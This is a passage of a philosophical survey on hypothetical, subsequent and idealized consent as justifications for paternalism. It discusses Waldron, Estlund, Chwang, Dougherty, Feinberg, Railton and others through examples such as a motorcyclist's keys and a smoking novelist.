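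Waldron also distinguished giving permission from taking on an obligation. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to perform it, but does not place herself under an obligation, as she would by making a promise. He thought that a hypothetical promise adds nothing to a person's obligations, but that hypothetical consent can affect what others may do to her. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who would agree, even if the victim never wakes up to confirm it. But nobody may use an unconscious man as a punching bag, or photograph his face for a sleeping-pill advertisement, just because he would have said yes. Waldron suggested that treating him in these ways may still be less wrong than treating him in ways he would never have accepted.

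A helmet law requires a rider to wear a helmet and permits the police to fine her if she does not. On Waldron's account, her hypothetical consent cannot create the requirement, though it might make the fine a lesser wrong. But unlike the people in his medical examples, who cannot speak, the rider can say whether she consents. Someone who appeals only to reasons may reply that her refusal is irrelevant, because their test does not depend on her will.

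Waldron saw that this reply creates a problem for liberals, who want to justify the social order to every person living under it. Real people do not always act on the reasons a theory attributes to them, and some have commitments that override the ordinary human concerns liberals appeal to. A Sikh who will not exchange his turban for a helmet has the usual reasons to protect his skull, but may think them trivial beside his faith. Telling him that a reasonable person would agree to the law does not help him. Waldron concluded that liberals must admit that they have many more real enemies than they usually pretend. The rider can add that if the law rests on reasons she rejects, its defenders should say so instead of appealing to her consent.

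### Reasons without a licence

Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, called Ronald Dworkin's argument the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers had accepted it. She agreed that a hypothetical agreement cannot be enforced. If I promise a man $25 to weed my garden and then do not pay him, he has a right to make me pay. But if he weeds it without asking, he has no claim on me, even if I would have agreed to pay $25.

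But Stark thought that most theories of hypothetical consent had a different aim. Few people believe that we must refrain from hurting each other only because we have consented to a rule against it, so a moral theory doesn't fail because the agreement it describes never took place. Such an agreement can show that a person has a reason to follow a principle of her own accord. Stark also rejected the view that the agreement only illustrates a fairness we could establish in another way, as in the poker game. On her reading of Rawls, there is no independent test of just principles. The fact that people who reasoned in the right way would choose them makes them just, much as a fair procedure makes its result fair, whatever the result is.

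Having a reason to do something is different from being willing to do it. Stark noted that a patient may have every reason to have an operation, but she does not have it voluntarily if the surgeon operates against her will. A state that wants to coerce its citizens therefore needs a separate argument that they are obliged to obey. Rawls offered one, claiming that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions.

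This lets the friend tell the rider that she has her own reason to put the helmet on, not just his. She may dispute that reason if the imagined choosers did not know about her quiet lanes. Even if she accepts it, she can object that he had no right to make her act on it. The state might reply that she has a duty to comply with just institutions. But she would have that duty under any tolerably just law, so it does not settle whether the state should pass this one. Her friend cannot appeal to the duty because he is not an institution.

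### When a refusal is void

Some agreements have no force even when people actually make them. Waldron quotes James Tyrrell, who argued in 1681 that nobody could be so void of common sense as to put himself absolutely at another's disposal, and that a slave may therefore defend his life against his master. David Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, asked why refusals should be treated more generously than agreements. We disregard consent obtained by threats, yet we usually assume that a refusal is valid however bad the motives behind it. He proposed that when it is wrong to refuse, the refusal is sometimes void, and the situation is then the same as if the person had agreed. He called this "normative consent".

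Estlund's main example is a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. It would be wrong for Joe to refuse, and Estlund found it implausible that he could escape her authority by despicably withholding his consent. He defined authority as the moral power to require someone to act by telling them to. Her authority can survive small mistakes, so if she sends Joe for bandages, he must fetch them even if he rightly thinks that water should come first. She also has authority over him if she never asked him to agree, since refusing would not have freed him anyway.

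Estlund thought that some wrongful refusals are still valid. A husband or wife may be wrong to refuse sex often, but the refusal still forbids it. If you have often lent me your car, I may be wrong not to lend you mine, but you may not take it. However, a roommate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund admitted that he did not know the general rule. He noted that ignoring a refusal of sex or of the car would let one person interfere with another's body or property, whereas ignoring a refusal of authority gives nobody permission to do anything and only puts the person who refused under a duty to obey any commands issued.

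Gopal Sreenivasan objected that consent is unnecessary in this argument. Whatever makes it wrong for Joe to refuse, such as the needs of the injured and the attendant's training, could put him under her authority directly. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, argued that Sreenivasan had mostly discussed when one person may act on another without consent, which normative consent was never meant to settle. Sreenivasan had suggested that acting without consent is permissible when it would be much better, all things considered. Estlund replied that authority is different, because someone may have it even when other moral considerations outweigh the duty to obey. Saying that a direct explanation might exist does not provide one, either. If I claim that you may take my car only under a contract, you do not refute me by saying that the conditions in which we signed might have given you permission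 without it.

The comparison with a contract makes normative consent look stronger than it is. Signing a contract is a further event that changes who may drive the car, whereas Joe's duty to agree follows from the crash and the attendant's position without anybody doing anything more, so it is harder to see what the duty adds. Estlund had a better argument in his earlier paper. A temple to the true god might be immensely valuable, but its builder could not command strangers to help, whereas someone organising the rescue of a drowning person could. The value of a task is therefore not enough to create authority, and he thought we could tell the two cases apart by asking whether it would be wrong to refuse. A critic can answer that the drowning person has a claim on our help and the temple does not, which explains the difference without mentioning consent. William Edmundson (2011) later argued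 that theories of this kind have too few of the virtues of real consent to establish a duty to obey the state.

The motorcyclist's case raises an earlier difficulty, because if she alone bears the risk, her refusal may be foolish but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. Joe's refusal would leave injured people without help, and the roommate's deprives someone else of music. The state could argue instead that she would be wrong to refuse its authority as a whole, because other people depend on it for their defence, and that her duty to obey extends to its mistakes, as Joe's does to mistakes about the bandages. She might then have to obey even a misguided helmet law. But Estlund distinguished whether anyone may issue a command from whether others must obey it, so she could fasten her helmet as the law requires and still complain that the legislature had no right to tell her to. Her complaint against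 her friend is simpler, because the friend is keeping her keys without her consent, much as the borrower in Estlund's example may not take the car without consent.

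## Whether later approval can justify an earlier intervention, 1972–2025

In his 1972 essay, Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager on the child's "future-oriented consent". Unlike hypothetical consent, this is an agreement that the parent hopes the child will one day actually give. Dworkin thought parents had a duty as well as permission to restrict small children, because they find it hard to put off a pleasure for long and face dangers they do not understand. The wager limits how parents may use this power. A mother who makes her son learn to swim can expect him to see the point eventually, but she has no reason to expect that if she keeps him away from other children because she is jealous of them.

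For adults, Dworkin appealed to the imagined insurance policy, and he did not claim that later approval is enough to justify a restriction. But later approval looks more promising than the policy in one way, because the person actually gives it. If the motorcyclist gets home and tells her friend that he was right to keep her keys, he doesn't need a theory of what rational people would agree to.

### Carter's conditions

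Rosemary Carter built a general theory on this idea in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). Paternalistic coercion seems to violate a person's right to be left alone, but people can give up this right by consenting. Carter used actual consent as the basis for a condition she considered both necessary and sufficient to justify paternalism.

A person can satisfy Carter's consent condition by explicitly agreeing to the interference, either before or after it. A person who is disposed to agree afterwards, if asked or given a relevant piece of information, also satisfies it. Carter dealt separately with people who cannot understand or manage the basic requirements of survival, because she thought they lacked the capacities on which rights of action depend.

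She also held that the approval does not count if the intervener obtained it by brainwashing the person, distorting the person's desires, beliefs or preferences, or withholding relevant information, as Ilona Phipps-Morgan reports in her thesis *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012). To judge beforehand whether genuine approval is likely, the intervener should ask whether the interference fits the person's permanent aims and preferences. The rider's friend might reason that the rider has always taken care of her health and that tonight's hurry will be over by tomorrow.

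Carter's condition includes the disposition to agree in order to cover people who are never asked. The rider may forget about the keys by morning, although she would say "no, that was fine" if her friend brought it up. The clause about information is more of a problem. Suppose a lorry had spilled gravel on the bend that night, and nobody ever tells her. If she would have approved on hearing about the gravel, Carter's condition is met, yet she may stay angry about the keys for the rest of her life. This consent is hypothetical, and actual consent was supposed to replace hypothetical consent. Donald VanDeVeer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) suggested the label "Hypothetical Atemporal Consent" for a view on which it matters only that a person would consent under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. With the clause about information, Carter came close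 to such a view.

### Whether consent can reach backwards

VanDeVeer mainly objected that a person keeps a right until she gives it up. The rider has a right to the keys when the friend pockets them at nine o'clock, and her approval at midnight does not change that. VanDeVeer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could remove an earlier right, and wondered whether defenders of this view needed causes that work backwards in time.

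Tziporah Kasachkoff makes a similar point about theft in *Paternalism: Does Gratitude Make It Okay?* (1994). If you steal my property, my later approval cannot turn the theft into a loan. Martin Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats her example and adds that rights would give people little protection if everyone had to wait to learn whether the owner would later waive them.

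Eric Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, admitted that most philosophers thought subsequent consent "dead in the water". He defended it partly because it might justify research on emergency patients, whom doctors have no time to ask, without appealing to paternalism or hypothetical consent. He argued that each objection to subsequent consent applies just as much to prior consent. Since everybody accepts that prior consent can make an act permissible, he concluded that the objections cannot refute subsequent consent either.

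Chwang held that consenting to an act essentially means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation and any right to press charges. He found it unremarkable that people can take this attitude to something that has already happened, and that future events can affect what someone may do now. He wrote, for example, that he can get a loan from a bank today because he will later pay it back with interest.

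The loan is a poor comparison because the borrower promises to repay, and the bank accepts the risk, when the loan is made. The bank was therefore entitled to lend even if he later defaults. Giving up a claim is a better test. If I tell you in advance that you may take my bicycle, you never owe me anything for it, but if you steal it and I later let the matter drop, I cancel a debt that you did owe me. Chwang comes close to conceding this when he tentatively suggests that subsequent consent might be a form of forgiveness, since people forgive wrongs. He can explain how the rider ends her quarrel with her friend at midnight, but he has not explained why the friend was entitled to take her keys at nine.

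### Being glad and not minding

In his 1986 book *Paternalistic Intervention*, VanDeVeer imagined a traveller whom a gang knocks unconscious on his way to an airport. He misses his flight, and the plane explodes, killing everyone on board. He will be grateful that somebody stopped him, but he has hardly consented to the assault. Husak describes a man who is heartbroken when his wife leaves him for someone else. He later marries a woman he loves more and decides that his first wife did him a favour. If the division of property from the first marriage depends on whether he consented to the separation, his first wife cannot now claim that he did.

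Chwang agrees that gratitude is not consent, and objects that the critics treated later consent as if it had to be gratitude. Each can occur without the other. I may consent to eat at your favourite restaurant, although I would rather eat at mine, because I am afraid of eating alone if I insist. Conversely, suppose a prankster throws my bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. I can be delighted with the result and still demand that he pay for my ruined belongings. The traveller is in the same position, so on Chwang's account he has not consented either. Later consent, as Chwang understands it, is more like his own reaction when a graduate student cited an unpublished draft of his paper and asked permission afterwards. He had no wish for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind, and said so.

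This answers the example of the plane, but it also makes later consent harder to predict and recognise. A friend who expects the rider to thank him has not shown that she will drop her complaint. Similarly, psychiatric patients surveyed about treatment they once resisted may be expressing relief rather than consent.

Angela Sun's *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025) argues that even a person who drops the complaint may have suffered a serious wrong. In Sun's example, a man agrees to an operation to repair his broken nose and tells the surgeon to do no cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like the results, does some anyway. The man wakes up, loves his new nose and has no intention of pressing charges. In a second version, he is upset, though not enough to sue, and his anger fades after a few years. Sun says that Chwang's view implies the surgeon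 did not act wrongly, which she finds implausible. Her objection seems right, because the surgeon ignored the patient's decision about his own face, and the patient's later acceptance of the result does not justify that.

### When the approval never comes

Husak tests future-oriented consent with the example of Billy, a four-year-old who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream. His father has explained why a balanced diet matters, to no effect, and now withholds the ice cream until Billy eats his vegetables. Billy protests loudly. Nearly everyone will think the father is justified, and Husak asks whether that justification can depend on what Billy comes to think. The father has to decide at dinner, so it does not help him to hear that nobody can know whether he is acting rightly until Billy makes up his mind many years later.

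Billy may also grow up too stubborn or stupid to appreciate what his father did, or a bus may kill him next week. The father does not seem to have done anything wrong in either case by insisting that Billy eat his vegetables. VanDeVeer had made the same objection with a bolt of lightning instead of a bus, complaining that the theory makes the morality of an interference depend on chance.

Chwang replied that we can judge an act either by the facts, including how things turn out, or by what the person acting could reasonably expect. If we go by the facts, death may leave the father without the consent he counted on. But an appeal to prior consent can also fail through bad luck. Suppose a patient refuses surgery, but someone forges her signature and the surgeon operates in good faith. By the facts, he had no consent. If we go by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, and neither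 did Billy's father. Chwang accused the critics of judging prior consent by expectations and subsequent consent by facts.

He is right that they cannot have it both ways, but his own account has a problem on the second reading. As he acknowledges, if expectations are what count, then strictly speaking the authority comes from the justified expectation of consent and not from the consent itself. Suppose that ten friends each take a rider's keys, and each has good reason to think there is a 90 per cent chance that the rider will later approve. Nine do, and the tenth objects for the rest of her life. Judged by expectations, her friend was as justified as the others, although she never consented. The forged signature is different because the patient had already made her decision, and the surgeon could in principle have found out what it was by asking her. When the tenth rider's friend takes her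 keys, she has decided against it, and he cannot consult a later decision that she has not yet made.

C. L. Ten, a philosopher who wrote on Mill, accepted that an intervention can be justified even if the person never approves of it. In a passage that The Victorian Web titles *Weak Paternalism*, he supposes that the man we pull back from the unsafe bridge condemns us for it. Any further interference would then be wrong, but the original rescue was still justified so long as we did not know that he would object. This seems right about the bridge, because the justification depends on what the rescuer knew at the time about the man's ignorance and probable wishes. The man's later approval could confirm that the rescuer guessed correctly, but it would not justify the rescue.

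Even if Billy survives, he may keep changing his mind. Husak imagines him resenting the rule, then welcoming it, then resenting it again, and asks which moment should count. Kasachkoff had asked whether there was any limit on how often a person's changes of mind could alter our verdict on a past intervention. Chwang answered that people vacillate before an intervention too. The last opinion before the act may not be the one that should count, since a patient may have said "no" yesterday when sober and "yes" a minute ago when drunk. And a defender of subsequent consent could just as well choose the first opinion after the act.

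That last suggestion would not help a parent. Billy's first thought after his father takes away the ice cream is that his father is horrible, whereas the wager was about what Billy would think as an adult who understands. Vacillation before an operation also has to end in practice, because the surgeon must decide whether to operate based on what the patient has said so far. After the operation, the patient can keep reconsidering for the rest of her life. Chwang accepts that subsequent consent gives a conscientious person more to think about, and regards this as an advantage. For Billy's father it is more of a burden, since he would have to predict both Billy's future opinions and which of them will prevail.

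### Approval that the intervener produces

Parents who rely on a child's later approval also shape the person who will give or withhold it. Peter Gardner, a philosopher of education, pointed out in 1983 that adults tend to remember their schooldays through "rose-tinted spectacles", and that some dismiss childhood suffering as unimportant, including their own. Such people will approve of almost anything their parents did. Chwang replied that we view the future through the same spectacles, and may agree to an operation without thinking about the pain. An ill-informed judgment is suspect whether it is made before or after the intervention.

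Deliberate manipulation is more serious. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who interferes with passers-by and then brainwashes them into consenting. Carter's safeguard excludes this case, but Chwang thinks we can also exclude it because the victim has changed her mind, and under any sensible rule for choosing between her opinions, the one she held before the brainwashing counts. He adds that nobody would accept prior consent obtained by brainwashing either. The parallel between prior and later consent holds here. If a hypnotist makes the rider ask him to take her keys, her request doesn't justify taking them, and neither would her thanks if he hypnotised her into giving them afterwards.

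But Chwang recognises that this does not help with children. Members of a cult raise their daughter under harsh restrictions and teach her the beliefs that make those restrictions seem right, and as an adult she approves. She has no earlier opinion for us to prefer, because she never had the chance to refuse. Ordinary parents do something similar. They make a child practise honesty and also teach her to value it, so when she thanks them she relies on values they gave her. Chwang says that only some of the ways an intervention can cause approval are legitimate. Brainwashing is illegitimate because it bypasses the person's reason, whereas the man at the bridge uses his own reason to decide whether he minds. Chwang admits that he leaves the general distinction "nebulous".

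Carter's ban on distortion meets the same difficulty. If it covered every influence on the child's desires, Billy's approval would not count if he had come to like vegetables through being made to eat them. If it covers only bad influences, we cannot tell from the approval itself which influences those are, since the cult's daughter may be calmer and surer of her approval than Billy ever is. It seems most useful to ask whether she has since met people who live differently, whether she could have left, and whether she would keep her view if she knew how her parents had produced it. These questions concern the years between the intervention and the approval, which the intervener often controls. Someone who relies on prior consent may have manipulated the person beforehand, but he cannot yet have changed her through the act she is judging. The problem recurs wherever someone can influence the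 preferences by which people will judge him, including through AI systems that shape what their users want.

### The refusal in between

The most serious objection is that later consent might justify sexual assault. Chwang considers a Don Juan who has sex with women who refuse him, with good reason to believe that they will always change their minds afterwards. This is rape regardless of how the women later feel about it.

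Chwang's first reply is that we probably imagine the women coming to welcome what happened, which is not consent in his sense. If we stipulate that a woman never welcomes it but afterwards does not mind, then "arguably Don Juan was permitted after all". Most readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory, but Chwang does not rely on it and goes on to grant that Don Juan must not proceed. He then observes that it would also be rape to have sex with a woman who agreed yesterday but refuses today. We conclude from this that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal usually outweighs consent given at some other time, not that prior consent never has any force. By contrast, if he agrees to sell you his Beatles albums tomorrow for $50 and then changes his mind, the law and morality need not protect his change of heart to the same degree.

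The comparison with prior consent weakens the case for subsequent consent more than Chwang allows. People appeal to prior consent mostly when nobody objects at the time, as when a patient agrees to an operation and is then unconscious during it. A defender of paternalism appeals to later approval because the person is refusing now. The comparable case of prior consent is therefore one in which she agreed earlier but refuses now, and there the refusal normally overrides the consent. If subsequent consent is only as strong as prior consent, we should expect a present refusal to override it too.

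Tom Dougherty's *Fickle Consent* (2014) gives an example that does not involve sex. Alfred has long wanted a pierced ear and makes an appointment with a friend to have it done, but on the day he loses his nerve. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment and regains it later, so he can point to consent both before and after the refusal. The friend still may not pierce the ear. He also may not cut across the lawn of a neighbour who gave him permission last week but withdrew it yesterday because she wrongly believes he stole her garden gnome, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will then say she would not have minded.

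Dougherty explains this by comparing rules that people might follow. If early consent were final, we could protect our plans against losing our nerve, but one careless "yes" might give someone lasting access to our homes or bodies. Present refusals are also much easier to establish than past or future consent, because you can ask the person now, but you have to remember what she said last week and guess what she will say next year. A rule that relied on future consent would produce many mistakes, even among people trying to follow it honestly. The rule that present refusal prevails applies only if the person is in a fit state to refuse. It also allows for binding contracts, and other considerations, such as her welfare, may outweigh it. So the rider's friend might still defend himself by pointing to the danger, but not by claiming that her expected approval cancels her refusal.

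Later approval can more easily justify an intervention when the person neither agreed to it nor refused it, because there is no refusal to override. The man at the bridge did not know the planks were rotten, and an emergency patient may be unconscious. Chwang's parallel is most plausible in these cases, but we can already defend the intervention in them by what the person would have said if there had been time to ask.

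### Earlier and later selves

People sometimes try to settle such conflicts in advance. When Husak wrote, most of the 48 American states that allowed gambling let people put themselves on a list that barred them from casinos. Gamblers in New Jersey had to enrol in person and could choose a minimum ban of one year, five years or life, which they could not revoke during that period. If they got into a casino and gambled anyway, they forfeited any winnings and did not get their losses back.

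Husak imagines a man, Smith, who signed up for a lifetime ban from casinos. Several years later he tells the casino manager that he has overcome his problem and would like to place a modest bet. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg would have told the manager to refuse. He held that when someone voluntarily gives up the right to change his mind, his earlier choice "must continue to govern". Husak thinks this goes too far, because people are bad at predicting what they will want in unfamiliar circumstances. Many young adults say that they would rather die than live with a severe disability, but want to go on living when they become disabled. Smith may also never have been an addict. Perhaps he signed up because his wife threatened to leave him if he gambled, and she has since left him anyway.

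Calling the list a contract does not help either. The casino gets nothing obvious in return for keeping Smith out, and the parties to a contract can agree to release each other. But Husak does not think Smith's present wish should automatically prevail, because people sometimes need others' help to resist temptation. He gives the example of Eric, who hands his car keys to his friend Jill at a party and begs her not to return them if he gets drunk. Eric will be furious tonight if she keeps them and tomorrow if she gives them back, but she should keep them.

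Husak claims that Eric's request plays no part in justifying Jill's decision to keep his keys. Patricia, another guest, is just as drunk and has mislaid her keys, which Jill finds. Husak thinks Jill should keep those too. He also concludes that the casino manager should treat Smith the same as Jones, a gambler who resembles him in every way except that he never joined the list. Odysseus's crew could have ignored his pleas even if he had given no orders, since nobody should obey a madman who tells them to steer towards their deaths. Husak allows that prior consent may shift the burden of proof and may be evidence that Smith has a problem. It also entitles others to be more insistent. If you ask me in the morning to make you go to the gym, I may nag you in the evening, but if you still refuse I must let you stay at home.

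The drunk guests are a poor test, because their drunkenness would justify Jill in keeping anyone's keys. Suppose instead that Smith and Jones are both sober adults who lose more at roulette than they would like. If the casino manager bars Jones for life on his own initiative, Jones can ask what business it is of the manager's. Smith, however, asked to be barred. Even if he may now withdraw the request, he has less reason to feel insulted when the manager hesitates. Husak concedes that by signing up Smith may have created a special relationship with the casino that entitles the manager to act, and that Jones has no such relationship with anybody. Paternalism towards Jones could then be justified in every other respect without anyone being entitled to practise it.

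Philosophers disagree most about people who change their minds without losing their reason. Dougherty borrows from Andy Egan the "Subtle Sirens", whose song changes what Odysseus wants without driving him mad, so that he calmly and rationally prefers to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks that sailors who keep him tied up are in effect kidnapping him. In a show of hands, an audience of philosophers disagreed by 27 to 10. Those who disagreed may have felt that the new preference was not really his, since the Sirens had put it there. But a gambler who has grown older, or a dieter who decides at a feast that she cares more about food than about her figure, has changed as everybody does. Phipps-Morgan, who gives the dieter example, concludes that the dieter's friend should let her eat, provided she has really reconsidered and is not just giving in.

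Sun discusses a 2013 video in which a woman named Jessica stands at the edge of a canyon, attached to a rope swing, and repeatedly tells her boyfriend not to push her. He pushes her and laughs. It later emerged that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she could not bring herself to jump, and that she was glad afterwards that he had. Sun thinks he wronged her despite her prior consent and later approval, although she allows that someone in his position may not deserve blame. At the edge, Jessica had learned how frightened she was, which she could not have fully known that morning. Sun also holds that the power to consent protects a person's experience of her own body at the time, as well as her considered plans, so nobody can give up in advance the ability to say stop.

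Sun limits this argument to serious interferences with the body, so it does not cover taking the rider's keys, which are only property. If the rider told her friend last week to keep them whatever she said, he has a stronger justification than the boyfriend, and a stronger one still if she is drunk tonight. If she is merely late, he has to decide whether being in a hurry has impaired her judgment or given her a good reason to leave at once. Feinberg generally advised following the most voluntary choice. Chwang doubts that this always works. He imagines a creature who spends his life happily wearing a red hat, except for five minutes of unusual lucidity in which he finds the hat demeaning and orders everyone never to let him wear it again. Chwang does not know what we should do when the creature asks for his hat after the five minutes end.

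## Whose idealized choice counts, from the 1980s to 2023

Chwang's creature gives his order about the hat during five minutes of unusual lucidity, and it is hard to say whether being lucid gives him authority over the rest of his life. Anyone who appeals to hypothetical consent faces a similar difficulty about the idealized self, the person as she would be with better information, reasoning or self-control. Others consult this self's choice in place of hers, though the idealized self, unlike the lucid creature, does not actually exist. There are also several ways to idealize a person, and they give different answers about what she would choose.

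A fifty-year-old novelist smokes twenty cigarettes a day. She has read the medical evidence and nursed her father through lung cancer. She likes to smoke while writing late at night, and would rather lose some years at the end of her life than give this up. Her brother has a key to her flat and is wondering whether to throw away any cigarettes he finds. She has told him not to, but he thinks she might agree if she saw the matter clearly.

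The brother could ask what a fully rational person would agree to. If such a person gives every year of life equal weight and counts smoking as a minor pleasure, she will agree to give up cigarettes. Or he could ask what his sister would agree to if she kept her own values and learned any facts she now lacks. She already knows nearly all of them, so she would still refuse. He could also imagine an ideal adviser, a version of his sister who knows what each life open to her would be like and considers what her actual self should want. The adviser might know that the novelist would be wretched for four months and then write as well as ever, or that she would never finish another book. The adviser's verdict therefore depends on facts that neither brother nor sister has. Finally, he could imagine that his sister cares about her health as much as he does. She would then thank him, but only because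 he has given her his own values.

### Generic and individualized consent

After criticising Gerald Dworkin's insurance argument, Donald VanDeVeer built his own theory on the person's actual values. VanDeVeer (1986), in *Paternalistic Intervention*, presumes that it is wrong to interfere with competent people for their own good, whether the state or a relative does it, and looks for an "autonomy-respecting" paternalism that can overcome this presumption. His principle of hypothetical individualized consent permits an interference, roughly, when this particular person would validly consent to it if she knew the relevant circumstances and nothing substantially impaired her normal capacity to deliberate and choose.

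These conditions remove obstacles to her judgment without making her wiser than usual. A generic rational chooser, by contrast, must rank health against pleasure, or a long life against an exciting one, and people can rank these differently without making a mistake. Whichever ranking the chooser adopts, some people will have to live by values that are not theirs. The generic test can also protect people too little. A man terrified of dying might want others to stop him from taking a risk that most rational people would happily accept.

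VanDeVeer's principle implies that the brother should leave the cigarettes where they are. The verdict would change if his sister accepted the figures for smokers in general but believed, for no good reason, that she was immune. She would then be mistaken about her own circumstances, and we would have to ask what she would say if she weren't.

Ronald Dworkin's objection to hypothetical contracts also applies to individualized consent, because the person has not actually consented. But the principle relies on such consent less than its name suggests. When a person is informed and unimpaired, what she would say is what she does say, so her refusal stands. The principle can override only refusals that result from ignorance or impairment, and these already give us reason to doubt a refusal, whatever we think of imaginary agreements.

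### Voluntary but unreasonable

In *Harm to Self*, Joel Feinberg (1986) reached many of the same verdicts without appealing to an idealized self. He held that the state may stop a person from harming herself only when her conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when temporary intervention is needed to find out whether it is. Philosophers call this view soft paternalism, though he thought it was hardly paternalism. He rejected hard paternalism, which also overrides voluntary choices and is roughly what Young called "strong" paternalism.

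Feinberg described a perfectly voluntary choice as one that a competent person makes without coercion, manipulation, ignorance or temporary distortions such as rage, fatigue or pain. He admitted that hardly any real choice would meet this standard. Nobody with a headache, for example, could voluntarily take an aspirin. He therefore made the standard stricter the more serious, probable and hard to undo the harm would be. We need not restrain a man who spreads cherry jam on his toast believing it is strawberry, but if he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, we must find out whether he knows what it is. We may not raise the standard because we think his goal isn't worth the risk, since that would replace his values with ours.

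A choice can therefore be unreasonable and still be voluntary. Some people prefer excitement to safety, or youth to old age, and have no regrets when they face the consequences. Feinberg borrowed Richard Arneson's example of Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*, who would manage his affairs far more rationally if a psychotherapist forcibly removed his passion for Catherine. A generic rational chooser might well consent to the treatment, but Heathcliff, whose passion is central to who he is, would not.

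The novelist resembles Mr. Roe, a patient in Feinberg's book who asks his doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe insists the drug is harmless, he is wrong about a medical fact, and the state may back the doctor. If he says he wants to harm himself, the doctor may suspect a disturbance and look for independent evidence of one. But if Roe says the pleasure will make the harm worth risking, and the danger is like that of smoking for twenty or thirty years, Feinberg would let him have the drug. Feinberg would also let a government tax cigarettes and repeatedly confront smokers with the ugly medical facts, but not forbid them to smoke. He worried, too, that people may know a danger only dimly, and suggested that someone who wants to try heroin might first talk to addicts. The novelist already has this kind of firsthand knowledge because she sat by her father's bed.

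Feinberg applied the same reasoning to motorcyclists. To get a licence, riders would have to take a state course with films of collisions and interviews with victims, then pass an exam. Anyone who still rode without a helmet would do so voluntarily, including riders who admit that they ought to wear one but can't be bothered. Feinberg and VanDeVeer may disagree about people who act against their own better judgment. Suppose the novelist wanted to stop smoking and kept failing. For Feinberg, acting against one's own better judgment can be fully voluntary, so the brother would need her to ask for his help. On VanDeVeer's principle, a strong enough craving might impair her capacity to choose, and her wish to stop would then show that she would consent. But if she has felt the craving every day for thirty years, it is not obvious that her "normal" capacities are those she would have without it.

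Feinberg called the generic version of hypothetical consent "a sham and an outrage" when used against the explicit choices of competent people. He complained that Rawls had moved from protecting people who lose their reason to protecting people who are merely foolish. If a foolish agreement is not real consent, he observed, people who married imprudently might never have consented to their marriages. He allowed hypothetical consent a limited use as a guide for those who must decide on behalf of some incompetent people. It may also be evidence of what an absent person would say, if we know that she is prudent. The brother doesn't need such evidence because he can ask his sister.

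Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, doubts that voluntariness matters as much as Feinberg thinks. He imagines young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older people tend to regret having started. Their choice is voluntary, so on Feinberg's view the older self must put up with what the younger one decided. Arneson also points out that a lucky person can have a splendid life without ever choosing carefully, while an unlucky one may always choose with great care and still meet disaster each time. He thinks an aim's worth depends on whether it would survive ideal critical scrutiny, not on whether the person ever scrutinises it.

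Feinberg could accept all this about luck and still say that the decision belongs to the person whose life it is. But Arneson points out that Feinberg has already taken a step towards idealizing, because he accepts that a serious factual mistake can make a choice nonvoluntary. Sometimes a factual mistake sustains one of a person's basic desires, and the desire would vanish if the mistake were corrected. Feinberg should then count acts that spring from that desire as less than voluntary too. If we keep correcting the person's beliefs until she has no false ones and lacks no relevant information, we arrive at a theory on which her good is what she would want if she were fully informed.

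### The ideal adviser

The American philosopher Peter Railton developed such a theory in two 1986 papers, *Moral Realism* and *Facts and Values*. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton gave him an idealized counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and circumstances, and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and Railton took this to show what is good for Lonnie.

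The counterpart advises Lonnie rather than choosing for himself. A counterpart who knew everything would have no use for a guidebook, but he would want Lonnie to buy one. Railton therefore asked what the counterpart would want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's constitution and limited knowledge. The novelist's adviser must likewise allow for the novelist's cravings and work habits, even if the adviser has lost all interest in cigarettes.

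David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could have the knowledge this requires. To judge how good various lives would be for her, the adviser has to know what they are like from the inside. She cannot always learn this from descriptions, since she may never have had the experiences that would let her understand them. She also cannot have first-hand knowledge of every life at once, because living some lives involves not knowing about others. For example, an Amish woman who has never learned what the wider world offers has an experience that the adviser, who does know, cannot share. Even if the adviser lived one life at a time and forgot each before starting the next, she would have to get all her memories back to compare them, and she would then remember contented ignorance as someone who is no longer ignorant. Sobel also suggested that the adviser,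 with her immense knowledge, might think she would be better off dead than living as one of us, just as many of us think about living with severe brain damage.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), examined how the information would affect the person who received it. How a life strikes us depends on our temperament and capacities. A shy person imagining a life in politics may notice only the exposure, while a gregarious one notices the company. An adviser who could fully appreciate every life would need traits that no one person can combine. Even if she had them all, she might differ so much from the novelist that the novelist would have no more reason to heed her than a well-informed stranger.

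The best reply to Sobel is that practical questions rarely require comparing every possible life. The brother wants to compare two similar lives for his sister, one in which she smokes and one in which she doesn't. She was a non-smoker as a girl, and she can talk to writers who have given up smoking. This makes the comparison manageable, but the information is no longer full, so somebody has to decide which parts of it matter. More information is not always better, since vivid knowledge of digestion could put her off her dinner without showing that she had any reason to skip it.

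Railton's formula helps answer Rosati, and the objection about the adviser who thinks us better off dead, because it tells the adviser to consider what she would want if she were about to live as the novelist. But she would still bring her own concerns to the question. If learning about other lives has made her care more about longevity than about novels, she will give the novelist's pleasures less weight. The difficulty grows when the advisers stand in for many people, as in "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to guide AI by what humanity would want if it knew more.

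Even a perfect adviser would not settle what the brother may do, because Railton was explaining what is good for a person, not when others may force it on her. The adviser might want the novelist to stop smoking and also want the brother to put the cigarettes back, since her good may include not having to quarrel with anyone about what she keeps in her own desk.

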